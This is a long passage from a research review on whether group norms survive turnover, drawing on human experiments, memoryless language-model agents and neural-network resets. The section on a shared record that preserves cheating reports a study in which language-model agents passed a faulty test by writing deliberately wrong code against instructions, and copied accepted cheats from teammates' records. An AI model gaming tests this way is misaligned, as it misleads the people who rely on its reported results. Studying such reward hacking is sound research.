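Turnover also helped in this experiment because newcomers were more generous than incumbents. In Ikariam, newcomers gave less. Otten and colleagues found that average contributions were 40–50 per cent on islands with very few newcomers over the whole period and about 10 per cent on islands with the most. The islands cover a much wider range of turnover than any laboratory study, but this is only a correlation. The newcomer prior may matter as much for cooperation as it did in the coordination game.

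Grund, Harbring and Thommes, in *Public Good Provision in Blended Groups of Partners and Strangers*, varied the replacement fraction by moving none, one, two or all four members of each group to other groups after each of ten rounds. Players could give up to 20 tokens per round.

| Members moved each round | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| None | 5.95 |
| One | 4.68 |
| Two | 3.97 |
| All four | 4.23 |

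Moving even one member reduced contributions, but there was no clear evidence that moving all four reduced them more than moving one or two. Members who moved gave less than those who stayed, who in turn gave less than members of fixed groups. In groups with one mover, 38 per cent of the movers gave less than one token per round on average, even though they had expected others to contribute.

The turnover in this experiment differed from that in Duffy and Lafky's, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. Here the same people moved every round and had no future with any group, whereas Duffy and Lafky's newcomers could expect to stay for up to 12 periods. The movers also brought experience from earlier rounds, so they weren't new to the game. Grund and colleagues think that movers and stayers saw each other as outsiders, which could reduce cooperation even if both had the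 same incentives. The experiment suggests that brief membership harms cooperation, but it doesn't show how fast a group can replace members who stay longer without losing cooperation.

The evidence that staggering itself helps is weaker. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared two-member organisations that replaced one member per period with ones that replaced both at the same time. When replacement was staggered, incoming members responded to the organisation's history, as the theory requires, but cooperation was at best slightly higher than when both members were replaced together.

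In their own experiment, Offerman and colleagues found that people rarely discover trigger strategies for themselves. Participants played the sequential game described above for real money, with a 10 per cent chance that each player would be the last. Although every player saw all the previous choices, only 5 of 31 choices were cooperative. Participants also wrote down complete strategies for the game, and 72 per cent planned to defect whatever happened.

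Other participants were advised to follow a grim trigger strategy, which meant cooperating as long as all earlier players had done so. They cooperated in 11 of 30 choices, and about half of them wrote strategies that made cooperation conditional on what others had done, but 42 per cent planned always to defect. When Offerman and colleagues simulated long sequences of the written strategies, cooperation started at 37 per cent but soon fell to 7 per cent, below the 18 per cent they found without advice. A single defector made every later player with a grim trigger defect. Cooperation rose to 23 per cent when the grim trigger was replaced with a strategy that did not punish players who had defected only to punish a defector.

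This experiment didn't vary the replacement rate or include a fixed group, so it can't show whether turnover helped or harmed cooperation. But it does show that the cooperation in the worked example is fragile. If some members always shirk, faster turnover would bring in the next shirker sooner, and a grim trigger would then end cooperation for everyone.

### Agents that don't foresee their removal

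Learning agents often lack the foresight that these models assume. If an operator resets a reinforcement learner's weights when replacing it, neither the agent nor its replacement can learn from the removal, so neither has a learned reason to shirk as its own removal approaches. The end-of-career effect could return if newcomers inherited their predecessors' weights and could observe their own age, because they could then learn over several lifetimes that no reward follows the last period.

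How much a reinforcement learner values the future usually depends on its discount factor, the weight it gives to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent values the future as if it had a 10 per cent chance of leaving at each step, even if the operator will replace it after two steps. In the group of four with effort costing 1, a discount factor of at least one-third is enough to make working at every age worthwhile under the grim trigger. Faster replacement would not change that incentive, but it could prevent the agent from discovering it, because the agent must shirk, lose the others' cooperation and connect the two before it is replaced.

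Agents that compare only current payoffs, like those in the replicator equation, don't respond to future punishment, so the prospect of leaving doesn't change their behaviour.

Language-model agents are closer to the players in the theory, because an operator can tell them the replacement schedule and they can reason about it. An agent told that the whole group will end after round 12 might work out that it has no selfish reason to cooperate, while one that doesn't know its removal date can't apply the same argument. Cooperation also depends on what the agent cares about. Duffy and Lafky suggest that some of their players may have contributed to benefit future members. An agent that valued its successors' earnings as much as its own would have a reason to work even in its last period, if its effort helped maintain the norm.

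## Can a norm outlast every agent that started it?

In a population that keeps replacing its members, the founders of a norm eventually all leave, so the norm survives only if it reaches newcomers who never met them. In the naming games of Steels and Kaplan, newcomers learned the vocabulary by talking to agents who already used it, and it outlasted several complete turnovers. People can also learn from advice, and agents that start with no memory may have only a written record to learn from. Most experiments that follow a norm past its founders use small groups and a single replacement schedule, so they are better evidence of how norms are passed on than of how much turnover they can withstand.

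### An exaggerated judgement

A still point of light in a dark room seems to move, and people find it hard to judge how far. Jacobs and Campbell used this illusion in 1961 to create a norm that had no basis in fact. In one version of the experiment, described by Caldwell and Millen (2008) in *Studying Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory*, two confederates of the researchers and one real participant estimated the movement in front of one another. The confederates went first and gave figures well above what they saw. After 30 rounds a new participant replaced one confederate, and after another 30 a second new participant replaced the other. The replacements continued for ten generations. Other versions used groups of one to four, with zero to three confederates.

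The exaggeration lasted for several generations after the last confederate had left. The encyclopedia entry *Autokinetic Effect* describes how newcomers kept shifting their estimates towards the group's standard even after the person who introduced it was gone. But the exaggeration shrank as more members were replaced, and estimates eventually returned to normal.

Such a norm fades because each newcomer passes on a weaker version of it, and nobody remains who could restore the original. Suppose each newcomer to a group of three reports 80 per cent of the average exaggeration they hear from the other two, and then sticks to that estimate. Once the confederates have left, the exaggeration halves about every five replacements. If newcomers report 95 per cent instead, it halves about every 20. In the contact model described earlier, a norm could settle at a stable level because a newcomer learned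 either all of it or none.

In this calculation the norm lasts for a fixed number of replacements, so replacing people half as often makes it last twice as long. If members also drift back towards their own perception while they stay, slower replacement prolongs the norm less. Jacobs and Campbell kept the interval between replacements at 30 rounds, so we can't tell from their results how much of the loss came from replacement and how much from time.

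They concluded that a lasting belief must have some value of its own. According to Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, they thought social influence alone could not withstand "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction", which here means towards the newcomer prior. Weick and Gilfillan followed up this work in 1971 by planting strategies for solving a task. Caldwell and Eve report that groups passed on an effective strategy faithfully for several generations but soon abandoned a more complicated one. However, *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* found that even ineffective practices can persist simply because they appeal to people.

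An arbitrary norm should last longer if newcomers have no strong preference for anything else. This may be why the drawing conventions in *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties* passed readily to new members. Each chain of participants developed signs so particular to it that experienced members of other chains couldn't understand them. Newcomers had to learn the local signs to communicate, whereas newcomers judging a point of light could always rely on their own eyes. The drawings also became simpler with use, so each chain kept a shared code but not its original signs.

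### Teaching newcomers

Jacobs and Campbell's participants heard one another's estimates, but members of most groups can also explain what they do. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues (2004) gave participants a reason to explain their choices. Groups of four repeatedly chose whether to solve an anagram on a red card or a blue card, and all four members had to agree. A red anagram paid each member 10 cents. A blue one paid 25 cents but was followed by a time-out. Every 12 minutes, a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member.

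The study used 278 students in 18 sessions, each lasting 10 to 15 generations. The last founder left at the fourth replacement, so every session continued for at least six generations without any founders. The researchers varied the length of the time-out between sessions but kept the replacement schedule the same. An anagram took about a minute to solve, which gives the following approximate earnings per person in one generation:

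| Time-out after a blue anagram | Always red | Always blue | What the groups chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $1.20 | $1.50 | A weak preference for blue, with frequent swings |
| 2 minutes | $1.20 | $1.00 | Mostly red, but two sessions later shifted strongly towards blue |
| 3 minutes | $1.20 | $0.75 | A strong preference for red in all six sessions by the fourth generation |

Baum and colleagues measured the strength of a tradition by counting the members who followed it without ever having seen the group choose the other colour, with some allowance for a single trial of that colour. Traditions strengthened over about five generations and then stayed about as strong, although no founders remained by then.

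Incumbents began teaching as soon as the first newcomer arrived. They gave accurate explanations about eight times as often as false ones, and rarely just told a newcomer what to choose. About 10 per cent of what they told newcomers was false when the time-out lasted two or three minutes, and 4 per cent when it lasted one. Some of the false explanations favoured the group's existing choice. For example, a newcomer who believed a false claim that time-outs lasted five minutes would have had less reason to try blue, so a false explanation, like a true one, could protect a norm. But in 30 of 224 generations, the group chose the less popular colour once, often to show the newcomer what happened.

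These traditions don't show that advice alone can keep a norm going. The groups mostly came to prefer the colour that paid more, and newcomers could check what they heard against their own earnings. With a one-minute time-out, variation in how long the anagrams took hid most of the difference in pay, and preferences fluctuated. But two groups in pilot sessions became fixed on blue even though red would have paid more. The experimenter eventually made them choose red a few times, and they immediately returned to blue.

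The need for agreement probably encouraged teaching, because nobody could earn anything until the newcomer agreed. Baum and colleagues expect that incumbents would teach less if each member could choose alone. Advice is also less effective when following it means giving something up. In a sequential game run by Offerman and colleagues, many players ignored advice to cooperate conditionally.

### Compliance without agreement

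Newcomers can adopt a group's behaviour without accepting the norm behind it, which matters once they are teaching later newcomers. Otten and colleagues examined this in a 2021 experiment with 64 groups of three. Each member had 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute to a common fund. For every token in the fund, two members received half a token each and the third received three-quarters. Some people think it is fair for everyone to contribute the same amount, and others think the member who benefits more should contribute more.

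After ten rounds, the researchers moved one member of each group to another group, and everyone played ten more. The newcomer shared the incumbents' view of fairness in half of the groups and disagreed with it in the other half. Members could pay to punish one another. After the change, average contributions were 69 per cent of the tokens in groups where the newcomer disagreed and 75 per cent in the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

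Newcomers who disagreed with the incumbents mostly gave way. They contributed according to their own view in the first round, but followed the incumbents' view more closely from the second. Punishment seems to have been an important reason, since newcomers who contributed a quarter of their tokens or less received about twice as much punishment as incumbents who gave equally little. But dissenting newcomers kept their own opinions about what was fair, and members of their groups shared fewer expectations and identified less with the group.

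Two of the three original members were still present when the experiment ended. If the replacements had continued, the next newcomer would have met an incumbent who followed the norm without agreeing with it. That incumbent might have preserved the norm by punishing any departure from the group's usual behaviour, or might have enforced their own view instead. The second is plausible because groups tended to contribute more when the newcomer favoured higher contributions than the person they replaced, and less when the newcomer favoured lower ones. A norm that survives one replacement through punishment could therefore still change over several.

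The 2024 review by Otten and colleagues finds that newcomers generally cooperate less than incumbents at first and then adjust, although Duffy and Lafky's newcomers were more generous than incumbents. If newcomers need time to adjust, their arrival rate should matter. Otten and colleagues' 2021 paper cites an experiment on growing groups by Ranehill, Schneider and Weber, in which adding several newcomers at once harmed contributions more than adding them in separate rounds. Salmon and Weber also found that faster entry was harmful, but that limiting the number of newcomers or requiring them to pass a quiz before joining reduced the harm. A growing group gains newcomers without losing incumbents, so faster replacement would probably do more damage than these experiments suggest.

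### Learning from what others left behind

Newcomers can sometimes pick up a practice without meeting anyone who follows it. Caldwell and Eve asked people to build the tallest tower they could from dry spaghetti and modelling clay. Each participant worked alone after studying photographs of the two previous towers in their chain. The first photographs showed towers the experimenter had built, with either a square or a triangular base. Each chain had five participants, and the last three never saw the experimenter's towers.

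In half of the chains, participants expected to be paid for the height of their tower. In the other half, the researchers told them that each tower would first undergo structural tests and might collapse. The tests never took place, but participants who expected them copied the photographs more closely. The last three towers in these chains shared, on average, about 2.2 of four coded features with the original design, compared with 1.25 in the other chains. The square design persisted at least as well as the triangular one, although it led to shorter towers.

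Uncertainty about the payoff therefore seemed to help a tradition here, whereas Baum and colleagues' traditions were weakest when the payoffs were hardest to tell apart. The risks were probably different. Someone who tried a new tower design might see it collapse, but a group that tried the other colour of anagram stood to lose a few cents. It is also unclear whether uncertainty slowed the loss of the original design, because the designs faded by a similar amount between the first two participants and the last three whether or not people expected the tests. The main difference was how much people copied at the start.

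In *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Millen, 2008), a new participant joined every two and a half minutes, watched others for five minutes and then had five minutes to build a paper aeroplane or a spaghetti tower. Newcomers could also learn from earlier planes and towers, which stayed on display with their measurements beside them. Over ten generations, the average best flight rose from 2.3 to 7.1 metres and the average tower height from 34 to 53 centimetres.

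Designs resembled those made shortly before them more than much earlier ones, so the groups were improving their methods instead of preserving them. A record that includes results can help newcomers abandon a practice as well as continue it. However, Caldwell and Millen ran no chains without the display and used only one replacement schedule, so it is unknown how much the display contributed or whether it would matter more if people stayed for less time.

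### Agents whose memory disappears every turn

Language-model agents allow a more extreme test, because an operator can wipe their context after every turn. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, ran groups of three agents for 100 cycles. Each agent began every cycle with no memory of earlier ones and received only a short instruction to explore and play, the cycle number and a description of its tools. It could read and write entries in a shared text store and exchange messages with the other two agents.

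Wiping every agent's context after each cycle amounts to replacing the whole group, so a norm could survive only outside the agents. The store could hold a norm, but not permanently. Letters and digits in an entry became more garbled as it aged. Entries more than three cycles old were likely to contain errors, and the system deleted entries after about 16 cycles.

Some invented names nevertheless stayed in use for almost the whole run. Jones and Hauert looked for terms that the agents used at least ten times over at least 20 cycles, with no gap longer than ten cycles. Such terms outlasted both the agents that introduced them and the entries in which they first appeared. Jones and Hauert also distinguished terms that appeared in several runs, which may just reflect the models' existing preferences, from those particular to one run, such as "Aetheria" and "Void Garden". In all ten runs, themes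 also recurred over periods longer than 15 cycles more than they would have if the passages had been in random order.

The agents preserved this material by reading it, summarising it and writing it out again, which reset its age. In some runs they kept adding to a few large entries, so 38 to 52 per cent of what they read from the store was garbled. In others they wrote new summaries every cycle and read them in the next, which kept the garbled share between 5 and 18 per cent. Agents in two runs put much of their material into entry titles, which stayed intact until the system deleted the entry.

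The survival of such a norm depends on how long an entry lasts and how often agents rewrite it. Suppose agents copy an entry accurately with the same probability in every cycle, and the system deletes any copy after a fixed number of cycles. The table gives the average number of cycles before the last copy disappears:

| Chance of rewriting per cycle | Copies last 5 cycles | Copies last 10 cycles | Copies last 20 cycles |
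|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 19 | 72 |
| 20% | 10 | 42 | 429 |
| 50% | 62 | 2,046 | About 2 million |

Making the record last twice as long can therefore make the norm last far more than twice as long. The rate at which agents are replaced matters only if it changes how often they read and rewrite the entry. An operator who relies on a record to preserve a norm needs to watch how fast the record decays as well as how fast agents leave.

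Frequent use matters because agents can't reread everything. The stores in this experiment grew to more than 100 entries on average, but the agents looked at only about eight per cycle. A rarely used rule could disappear from such a store even if every agent would have followed it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents lost their duties partly for a similar reason.

Copying can also change a norm. If each record is deleted after 16 cycles, agents must rewrite a name at least six times for it to last 100 cycles. A more durable record needs less copying, so the norm should be more likely to survive and less likely to change. If agents also keep memories, they can restore a damaged record, and newcomers can learn the norm from the record after everyone who knew it has left. The norm then disappears only if the record and the memories are both lost before either can be restored from the other.

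These are reasons to expect a link between decay and survival, but Jones and Hauert didn't test it, because they used only one decay rate and ran no comparison without decay. Shared names are also a weak kind of norm, because the agents lost nothing by using them and no agent objected if another didn't.

### A record that preserves cheating

A shared record can also preserve harmful behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so an honest solution failed it. An agent could pass by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, but the instructions forbade this and told agents to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task properly. In team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' submitted code, which usually labelled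 each submission as accepted or rejected.

In teams whose members produced the record themselves, 94 per cent of agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work. In later experiments, Vaid planted code from a cheater in the earlier experiment in the records of new agents. In one of these, 81 of 84 agents cheated after seeing the code labelled "accepted". The agent that wrote it was no longer present, so removing a cheater does little if other agents can still see its work.

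None of the 17 experiments varied the replacement rate, but one replaced an agent between tasks. The first agent worked on a problem with a record that either showed an accepted cheat or was empty, and then wrote notes. A fresh agent received only those notes and worked on a new problem with an empty record. It cheated in 39 per cent of cases if its predecessor had seen a cheat and 32 per cent if not, a difference that could be due to chance. When the same agent continued to the second problem in one conversation, the figures were 70 and 32 per cent. Replacing the agent therefore removed most of the effect, but in this test the new agent also could not see the record from the first problem.

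Vaid's figures can be used to estimate how long a norm would last if the agents were replaced but the record stayed. Suppose an operator replaces all four members of a team after every round, and the newcomers see only the labelled code from the round before. If all of that code is honest, each newcomer has a 4 per cent chance of cheating, so the chance that at least one cheats is 15 per cent. An honest team would therefore last about seven rounds on average. Once the record includes an accepted cheat, each newcomer has a 94 per cent chance of cheating, and the chance that none of the four cheats is about one in 77,000. Cheating would continue almost indefinitely, even though no agent stayed for more than one round.

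The real odds of recovery are probably better than that, because the calculation treats each agent's choice as independent. Some problems may be harder to cheat on than others, which would lead whole teams to stay honest. Cheating may also be tied to a particular problem. In networks of 256 agents, where the code carried no labels, cheating spread on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

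It is also debatable how far the cheating was a norm. The record gave agents a working method as well as a sign that others had used it. Even an anonymous snippet of cheating code raised the number of lone agents who cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60. But approval clearly mattered too. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, even though agents could still see the same code.

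The choice of model made a large difference. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and every other OpenAI model Vaid tested also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw one. Replacing agents might therefore end the cheating if the new agents ran on a different model, but not if they were copies of the old one.

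Corrections worked best when they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one already marked as accepted in the record. An honest agent's note in the record itself made almost no difference. Rejecting cheats wasn't enough to stop later agents from cheating either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

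Vaid did not test whether deleting a cheat from the record would stop it from spreading. Deletion seems more promising than replacing the agents that copied the cheat, but agents may still cheat when the record is empty. A third of the agents in the team experiment cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything, largely because their instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

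## What happens when neural networks in a population are periodically reset?

When Vaid replaced a language-model agent, the newcomer ran on the same network as its predecessor, so it could still write code. Resetting a network's weights to random values erases the ability to play the game as well as the norm, so the newcomer has to learn both by training with the agents that remain.

Most experiments with periodic resets date from 2019 to 2024 and used small networks that had to invent a language. Researchers mainly studied how resets change the language, so the results are less informative about how many resets it can withstand.

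### The generational training loop

The loop that Cogswell and colleagues used has five steps:

1. Pick two agents at random and let them play the game many times.
2. Adjust the weights of both agents so that choices that earned a reward become more likely.
3. Repeat with other pairs until the replacement interval is over.
4. Choose one or more agents and reset their weights to random values.
5. Return to the first step with the newcomers and the remaining agents.

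A newcomer starts by choosing symbols almost at random. It isn't explicitly trained to copy other agents, but it earns rewards sooner when it happens to use symbols as its partners do. The partners' weights also keep changing, so the partners may adapt to the newcomer.

In distillation, by contrast, a newcomer first trains to reproduce its predecessor's behaviour and only then starts to learn from the task. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) describes such a cycle. An agent learns to solve a task in an interaction phase, and a newly initialised agent then learns its language in an imitation phase. Distillation raises the newcomer prior. If the imitation were perfect, every newcomer would arrive with the norm, and the norm would persist at any replacement rate, whether it was good or bad.

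### Learning a language from its remaining speakers

In Cogswell and colleagues' game, one agent sees an object, such as a solid purple square, and the other has to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. They exchange single symbols over two rounds, and each earns a reward if the second names both attributes correctly. Colour, shape and style each have four possible values, so there are 64 objects.

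The researchers tested whether replacement makes a language compositional, meaning that its messages consist of reusable parts. If one symbol always means purple, agents can use it for a purple object they have never seen. The researchers therefore withheld all objects with certain pairs of attributes during training, such as green dotted ones, and later tested the agents on them. Guessing would get both attributes right about 6 per cent of the time. With replacement, accuracy rose from 13 per cent to 46 per cent in the best configuration.

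Training with replacement worked better than equally long training without it, whatever the size of the vocabulary and whether or not the answering agents had a memory. Without replacement, populations of ten agents usually did better than single pairs, but the difference was clear in only two of the four settings.

Newcomers seem to have learned the existing language. Agents from the same population chose much more similar words than agents that had trained in separate pairs, and replacement made their word choices even more similar. In one run, a newcomer apparently learned the language's faults too. After about 3,000 rounds of training, this answering agent led its partner to make the same mistakes as an agent with 13,000 rounds did, for instance about green circles and red triangles.

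The runs were too short to test well whether a language can outlast its founders. Each population had only seven replacement events, each replacing a fifth of its agents. Under oldest-first removal, the last founders left at the fifth event, about 63 per cent of the way through the run. Under random removal, about one founder in five would still have been there at the end. The runs all used the same replacement interval, so the results don't show whether faster replacement would have improved the language further or destroyed it.

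### Small and large disruptions

Li and Bowling measured how much a reset disrupts communication. Their speaker, which they never reset, described one of 32 coloured shapes with two symbols, and each listener had to pick it out of five objects. When the researchers reset one listener at a time, they found the following:

| Listeners | Iterations between resets | Success just after a reset | Structure score after training |
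|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 20% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 55% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 600 | 82% | 0.56 |

Each listener lasts 6,000 iterations in all three rows, so the replacement rate is the same and only the share replaced at each event differs. A new listener guesses correctly 20 per cent of the time, and experienced ones about 90 per cent. With one newcomer in the group, the average would be 55 per cent for two listeners and 83 per cent for ten, so the dips come almost entirely from the newcomer, while the other listeners still understand the speaker.

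The structure score is the correlation between how similar two objects are and how similar their messages are. A perfectly compositional language scores 1. With a single listener and no resets, the score fell to 0.51.

To measure ease of teaching, Li and Bowling froze the speaker and trained 30 new listeners with it for 1,000 iterations. New listeners learned faster if the speaker had trained with resets. Without resets, the language became harder to teach as training went on. Both methods reached a success rate of around 97 per cent by the end, so the final success rate alone would not have shown this difference.

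With ten listeners, resetting them all at once produced a language that was easier to teach than the one produced by resetting them one at a time. Its structure score was 0.59. With two listeners, the results for teaching were mixed. Li and Bowling think large disruptions help by making the speaker try new messages. When no listener understands the speaker, it earns few rewards and its choice of symbols becomes more random, partly because the training method gives a small bonus for variety. It can then move to messages that new listeners learn more quickly. If nine out of ten listeners still understand the speaker, there is little pressure on it to change. When the researchers halved the bonus, the speaker explored too little for the resets to show an effect.

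In the model of learning by contact, replacing agents in large batches did the most damage to a norm, but here it improved the norm, partly because the speaker always remained and so no reset could erase the language. But improving the convention also meant changing it. Staggered resets preserved the existing language better, which is an advantage only if that language is already good.

Li and Bowling also tried 512 objects and found the same trends. They lengthened the listeners' lifespan to 15,000 iterations because the larger language took longer to learn. The change shows that lifespan has to increase with learning time, but it doesn't test different lifespans on the same task.

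### Which findings have held up

In 2022 it was still unclear how closely these artificial languages resembled human ones. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) compared experiments on networks with three findings about people. Networks, like people, learned compositional languages more easily. But they seemed to cope with new objects just as well without a compositional language. Larger groups of networks also did not reliably develop more structured languages, as larger groups of people do.

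Galke and Raviv (2024), in *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks*, concluded that periodic resets are the most reliable way to produce compositional languages. Resetting some of the agents, or even parts of a single agent, is enough. They also traced the puzzle about new objects to the structure score, which can underrate a compositional language that has several words for the same thing. A reanalysis that allowed for such variation found that compositional structure does help with new objects. The effect of group size reappeared, at least in part, when agents learned at different speeds or when each agent's abilities to speak and listen were linked.

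The problem with the structure score affects only some of the earlier evidence. Li and Bowling used that score, but they also measured directly how quickly new listeners learned. Cogswell and colleagues tested agents on withheld objects and didn't need the score.

Resets also led to more structured communication in a more recent study, *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026). Kaszyński trained two senders to describe videos of balls rolling down a ramp, so that a receiver could tell which ball was bouncier and which had more friction. Every 40 epochs, he reset all three receivers to random weights but let the senders keep theirs. The senders developed compositional codes in 54 per cent of 80 runs, compared with 20 per cent of runs without resets. However, average accuracy on new combinations of properties was about 78 per cent with or without resets.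 When Kaszyński divided each video among four senders instead of two, the code was compositional in every run, so resets were not the only factor. He tested only one reset interval.

These results may also depend on the agents' roles, since each agent in these experiments had only one role in the game. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, compared such populations with ones in which every agent both spoke and listened. They trained both kinds until communication succeeded 95 per cent of the time. When agents took both roles, two of them chose the same symbol for the same scene 74 per cent of the time. When half only spoke and half only listened, the figure was 16 per cent, because the listeners had learned a separate language for each speaker. A population with fixed roles can therefore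 recover its success after a speaker is reset without recovering a shared convention, because the listeners may learn the new speaker's language too.

Toquebiau and colleagues also measured how quickly a new listener learns. They first trained populations of 100 agents that differed in how strongly their members tended to imitate one another, which made some populations' conventions more uniform than others. A newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to understand the least uniform conventions and fewer than 5,000 for the most uniform. In the model of learning by contact, halving the learning time doubles the replacement rate that a norm can survive, so the populations with the most uniform conventions might withstand about twice as much turnover as those with the least uniform. But the researchers added one newcomer to each population and replaced nobody, so this prediction remains untested.

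### Generations that watch their predecessors

Newcomers can also learn by watching. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, let each generation of agents observe the previous one while it learned a task. The newcomers earned points only for doing the task well, not for imitating, and they were free to ignore what they saw.

The researchers used three tasks. In one, agents guessed the digits of a hidden sequence. In another, they had to reach a series of goals on a grid in the right order, seeing only the nine squares in front of them. In the third, a version of the travelling salesperson problem, they looked for a short route through a set of cities without seeing all the cities' locations.

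A generation could mean one of two things. In the first version, all generations shared the same trained weights, but each began with no memory of the current problem. In the sequence task, an agent had four attempts. It could see its predecessor throughout the first attempt, for two-thirds of the second, for one-third of the third attempt and never in the fourth, so it had to remember what it had seen and find out more for itself. In the second version, each generation trained from random weights, and the share of time in which it could see its predecessors fell steadily from 100 per cent to zero.

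Cook and colleagues compared these generations with single agents that had as much experience as all the generations combined. When each generation trained from scratch, the first to learn from predecessors did better on the sequence task than an agent that had trained for five lifetimes. On the travelling salesperson problem, it took two generations to outperform the single agent, and later generations improved little. Generations also did better than single agents on the grid task, and on all three tasks when the generations shared the same weights.

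The balance between watching and exploring affected these gains. Before the tests with shared weights, agents practised beside an expert that made deliberate errors. They came to depend on the expert if it was too accurate, and later generations improved less, but they never learned to make use of others if it was too erratic. On the grid task, even successful agents did slightly worse in their last attempt or two, when they worked mostly or entirely alone.

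The length of a generation was fixed for each task, so the comparison is between one replacement schedule and no replacement. When agents trained from scratch, for example, a generation lasted 100,000 steps for the sequence task and 300,000 for the travelling salesperson problem.

The habits these agents passed on can also hardly be called norms, because the correct digits are the same whatever other agents do, and an agent is not penalized merely for differing from its predecessor. The predecessors' weights were also frozen, so newcomers could not change them, whereas in the loop of Cogswell and colleagues, incumbents kept learning and could drift towards the newcomers. Finally, for some tasks the researchers chose the best member of each generation as the model for the next, so part of the gain may come from selection.

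### Why a new network can learn what an old one can't

Cook and colleagues think their long-lived agents did worse because of primacy bias, a tendency to rely too much on early experience. They tested this on the sequence task by periodically resetting the last two layers of the agents' networks. Resets helped single agents, and combining resets with generations worked better than either method alone.

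Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the bias with a simulated four-legged robot. They updated a network 100,000 times on its first 100 observations and then trained it normally. After almost a million further steps, the network still hadn't recovered. In a second experiment, a robot failed to learn to run because its network was updated nine times after every step. A network with fresh weights quickly learned to run from the same stored experience, so the failing robot had collected useful data but could no longer learn from it.

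A neural network can lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from the lock-in of simple reinforcement learners, in which old experience outweighs new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on thousands of equally difficult image-recognition tasks, one after another. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse. Networks can also lose plasticity when the task stays the same. A simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million time steps, then got worse, and after 20 million it failed every time.

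*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms: units in the network stop responding, weights grow too large, and internal features become too alike. These don't always occur together, and the precise cause is unknown, according to *AltNet* (2025). Random new weights have none of these problems, which would explain why a reset helps even though it erases what the network had learned.

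Nikishin and colleagues completely reset some networks every 200,000 steps, and the average score on a set of simulated robot tasks rose from 501 to 656. On tasks where the bias did no harm, the agent returned to its previous level within a few thousand steps. But these agents kept their replay buffer, the store of past experience from which they train, and emptying it periodically was very harmful. An agent that keeps its buffer isn't a fresh learner in the sense used for populations, because it inherits its predecessor's experience. In a population, the buffer could also be out of date, because it records how the others behaved before the norm changed.

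Agents can be replaced too slowly as well as too quickly. Those that stay in a population for too long can lose plasticity and become unable to learn a different norm if the current one has to change. Nobody seems to have measured both the slowest and fastest workable replacement rates in the same population, so it is unknown how far apart they are.

An operator can also renew a network without replacing the whole agent. Dohare and colleagues kept networks able to learn by resetting a tiny share of their least-used units at each step, which amounts to staggered replacement inside a single agent. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) uses several networks to control one agent and resets them in turn, to avoid the collapse in performance that follows when an agent's only network is reset.

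### Resets in cooperative teams

Most of this research concerns agents that learn alone. *PRIME* (2026), which proposes a method for teams of drones that provide emergency communications, notes that few of the remedies have been tested in cooperative training with several agents.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stagnant Neuron*, found that teams lose plasticity too. They trained teams on a series of tasks and then returned them to the first. Given as much training as before, the teams failed to regain their old performance and did worse than teams of new networks. Forgetting alone doesn't explain this, because the teams could have relearned a task they had only forgotten.

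Many of the neurons that had almost stopped changing were in the mixing network, which combines the members' estimates of how good their actions are into one estimate for the team. The members share this network during training, so resetting them one at a time would leave much of the problem in place, even after every member had been reset.

Liu and colleagues' remedy replaces each of these neurons with three: a frozen copy of the original, a new neuron that can learn, and another that cancels out the new one's initial output. Immediately afterward, the team behaves exactly as it did before, but it can now change. In their tests, this worked better than earlier methods of restoring plasticity. If it also works in larger populations, an operator could restore incumbents' ability to learn without erasing any norms they follow.

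### When agents can gain at a newcomer's expense

In all the language games, the agents share a reward. A reset lowers everyone's reward until the newcomer has learned the convention, so the incumbents benefit if it learns quickly. In a social dilemma, the incumbents may not benefit from the newcomer learning the norm quickly.

In the public goods game described earlier, a player with random weights might contribute about half of its ten tokens. If it joins three free-riders, each of them earns 12 tokens instead of 10, so they have no reason to change. If it joins three players who contribute everything, it earns 19 tokens and they earn 14 each. Ordinary training will still teach it to free-ride unless the others make free-riding unprofitable.

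A new network also cooperates by chance about half the time when its only options are to cooperate or defect, whereas it picks the conventional symbol out of 64 less than 2 per cent of the time. Resets could therefore raise cooperation even if no network has learned a cooperative norm, as in the replicator equation without punishment. Restoring plasticity would not necessarily help either, since a network that learns well may just learn sooner that defecting brings a higher reward.

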